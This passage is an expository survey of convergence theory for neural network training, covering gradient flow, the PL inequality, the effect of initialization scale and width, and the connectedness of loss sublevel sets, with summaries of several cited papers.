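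They prove that if gradient flow on the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum, provided that the initial neurons cover all directions and some technical conditions hold. The idea is that, at any non-optimal distribution, adding a small amount of some neuron would lower the loss. If the neurons still cover every direction, some already point close to that neuron's direction, and they would grow and keep the flow from converging there. A distribution made up only of dead neurons doesn't meet the coverage condition, even if there are infinitely many of them.

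The theorem gives no width at which a finite network behaves this way, and Du and colleagues remark that its results for ReLU were only formal. For linear networks, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that gradient flow, and gradient descent with small enough steps, converge exponentially if a quantity computed from the starting weights is positive. At small widths, this quantity can be zero for the sampled weights even when it is positive for the distribution they were drawn from.

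### Scale, signs and data

The scale of the random starting weights can change the outcome on the same data. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies training from very small weights. The neurons' weight vectors then change direction much faster than they grow, so they gather in a few directions before the network has fitted anything, and from then on even a very wide network acts like a narrow one.

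Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for one regression problem with noisy linear targets, gradient flow ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution once the number of samples exceeds order d³ log d. This holds at any width, so the training loss never reaches its minimum. With the larger starting weights of Du and colleagues' theorem, a wide enough network would fit the same samples exactly, including the noise. The sublevel sets are connected in both cases. Boursier and Flammarion regard the failure to reach the minimum as useful, because the least-squares solution does almost as well as possible on new data.

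This gathering is harmless when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that, for N such inputs, 4·log(N/ε) neurons are enough for gradient flow to reach zero loss with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, that is 47 neurons. Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular when their dimension is of order N², or about a million in this example.

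The proof by Dana and colleagues requires each output weight to start with a magnitude at least as large as the length of its neuron's incoming weight vector. Gradient flow then never changes the output weight's sign. This fixed sign was an obstacle in the networks that Nurisso and colleagues studied, but it helps here. As in Safran and Shamir's count, each sample needs one neuron that responds to it and has the right sign. The proof shows that at least one such neuron stays active for each sample, which keeps the PL ratio positive along the whole path. Dana and colleagues note that the default starting weights in the software library PyTorch are very unlikely to meet the size condition.

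In deep linear networks, a disconnected sublevel set can even help training. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. It proves that gradient descent converges to a global minimum exponentially fast if neighbouring layers start approximately balanced and the starting loss is lower than at any point where the product of the weight matrices lacks full rank. If either condition on the start fails, convergence can fail too. For the loss (vw − 1)², the second condition means starting with a loss below 1, where the sublevel set has two pieces. The points with vw = 0 separate these pieces and have loss 1. Descent cannot reach them from a lower loss, so it stays away from the saddle at the origin.

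When the inputs are linearly independent, a special starting point can remove the need for a wide network. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (2022) gives conditions under which gradient descent with a small enough step size reaches zero squared error when the first layer's weights start at zero and the output weights are large enough.

### Extra neurons and nearby minima

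In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026), Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues study how extra neurons change the set of global minima. They assume that a smaller "teacher" network can produce the targets exactly. Splitting one of the teacher's neurons into copies, as Ding and colleagues did, gives a wider network that computes the same function, but the loss has different curvature around the minimum.

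Suppose the loss has curvature 9 along a neuron's incoming weight and 1 along its outgoing weight, with no interaction between them. Splitting the neuron into three equal copies divides the first curvature by three and multiplies the second by three, so both become 3. The added directions are flat. Gradient descent converges fastest when the curvatures are similar, so the wider network has a better-conditioned minimum. Sareen and colleagues prove that equal splits always preserve the product of the non-zero curvatures but can reduce their sum.

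They also bound how the probability of starting within a distance ε of a global minimum changes when a network of width n gains one neuron. The derivation is for one input and one output. The probability grows by a factor of at least

0.156·s·(n + 1)²·((n + 1)/n)ⁿ·(ε/C)^(1/4),

where s is the sum of the sizes of the teacher's output weights and C bounds how fast the loss rises along an almost flat direction. For s = 1 and ε/C = 10⁻⁸, this factor exceeds 1 from width 15 onwards. It can't hold at every width with s, C and ε fixed, because the repeated growth would push the probability above 1. The bound also doesn't say how large the probability is to begin with.

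In experiments with fully connected networks, conditioning improved and training took fewer steps as width increased. Conditioning also improved with width in convolutional networks and small transformers. These measurements describe the minima that training reached, so they do not show how much starting closer to a minimum contributed. Sareen and colleagues call their analysis an existence result that does not prove which minima gradient descent finds.

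In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) study ReLU networks that learn from a teacher with Gaussian inputs. They find that with extra neurons, SGD reaches global minima more easily and converges to bad solutions less often. This agrees with the earlier runs in which two extra neurons were enough to avoid every bad minimum.

### What holds from every start

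The known guarantees that hold from any starting point concern the gradient rather than the loss. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers feedforward networks of any width and depth, on any data set and from any starting weights. The activation functions must be smooth, like softplus and tanh but not ReLU, and the step size must shrink suitably as the weights grow.

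One proven result is that the smallest squared gradient in the first T steps falls at least as fast as a constant times T^(−1/L) in a network with L layers. Halving this bound takes 2ᴸ times as many steps, or 1,024 times as many for ten layers. The gradient can be small near a global minimum, but also near a saddle or a bad local minimum, or when the weights drift to infinity at a high loss.

Extra width has not yet been shown to guarantee that training reaches a global minimum from any starting point. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) goes beyond lazy training, and one layer with more than Nd neurons is enough to meet its width condition. It proves that gradient descent converges to the neighborhood of a stationary point, and separately that stationary points outside an exceptional set are global minima. It does not claim that gradient descent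 always avoids that set.

### From the PL inequality to connected sublevel sets

If the PL inequality held on the whole parameter space, gradient flow would lead to a global minimum from every starting point, and the sublevel sets would be connected. Thoma and colleagues prove the connectedness for continuously differentiable functions whose set of minima is bounded, using Katriel's 1994 mountain pass theorem. The theorem applies to functions that increase at infinity, meaning that for any given point, the function is higher everywhere far enough away. For such a function, if two points are separated by a ridge that stays above both by some fixed amount, there is a stationary point higher than both.

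Suppose the sublevel set at α splits into two separate parts. A ridge above α separates them, so there is a stationary point with loss above α. This contradicts the PL inequality, which allows stationary points only at the lowest loss. The ridge argument requires the loss to grow without bound at infinity. It does, because the set of minima is bounded and, by the earlier limit on distance, a point at distance r from the nearest minimum has an excess loss of at least μr²/4.

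When the gradient is locally Lipschitz, a direct argument shows that sublevel sets are connected without requiring the set of minima to be bounded. Gradient flow carries every starting point to a minimum, and this minimum varies continuously with the starting point. Any two points in a sublevel set flow down to minima within that set. If every point on the straight segment between these two minima also follows the flow, the endpoints form a path of minima that joins them.

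Ordinary networks fail the conditions in several ways. Rescaling neurons makes a ReLU network's set of minima unbounded, ReLU is not differentiable at zero, and cross-entropy loss may have no minimum.

More fundamentally, the PL inequality fails at some points in parameter space. If a network has no biases and its activation function is smooth and zero at zero, the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, yet the loss there is usually far from its lowest value. With ReLU, dead neurons produce regions of zero gradient. Weight decay would make the set of minima bounded, but with one hidden layer the gradient is still zero when all the weights are zero. The convergence theorems for wide networks avoid these points because they establish the inequality only near a random starting point, and this local result implies nothing about sublevel sets elsewhere.
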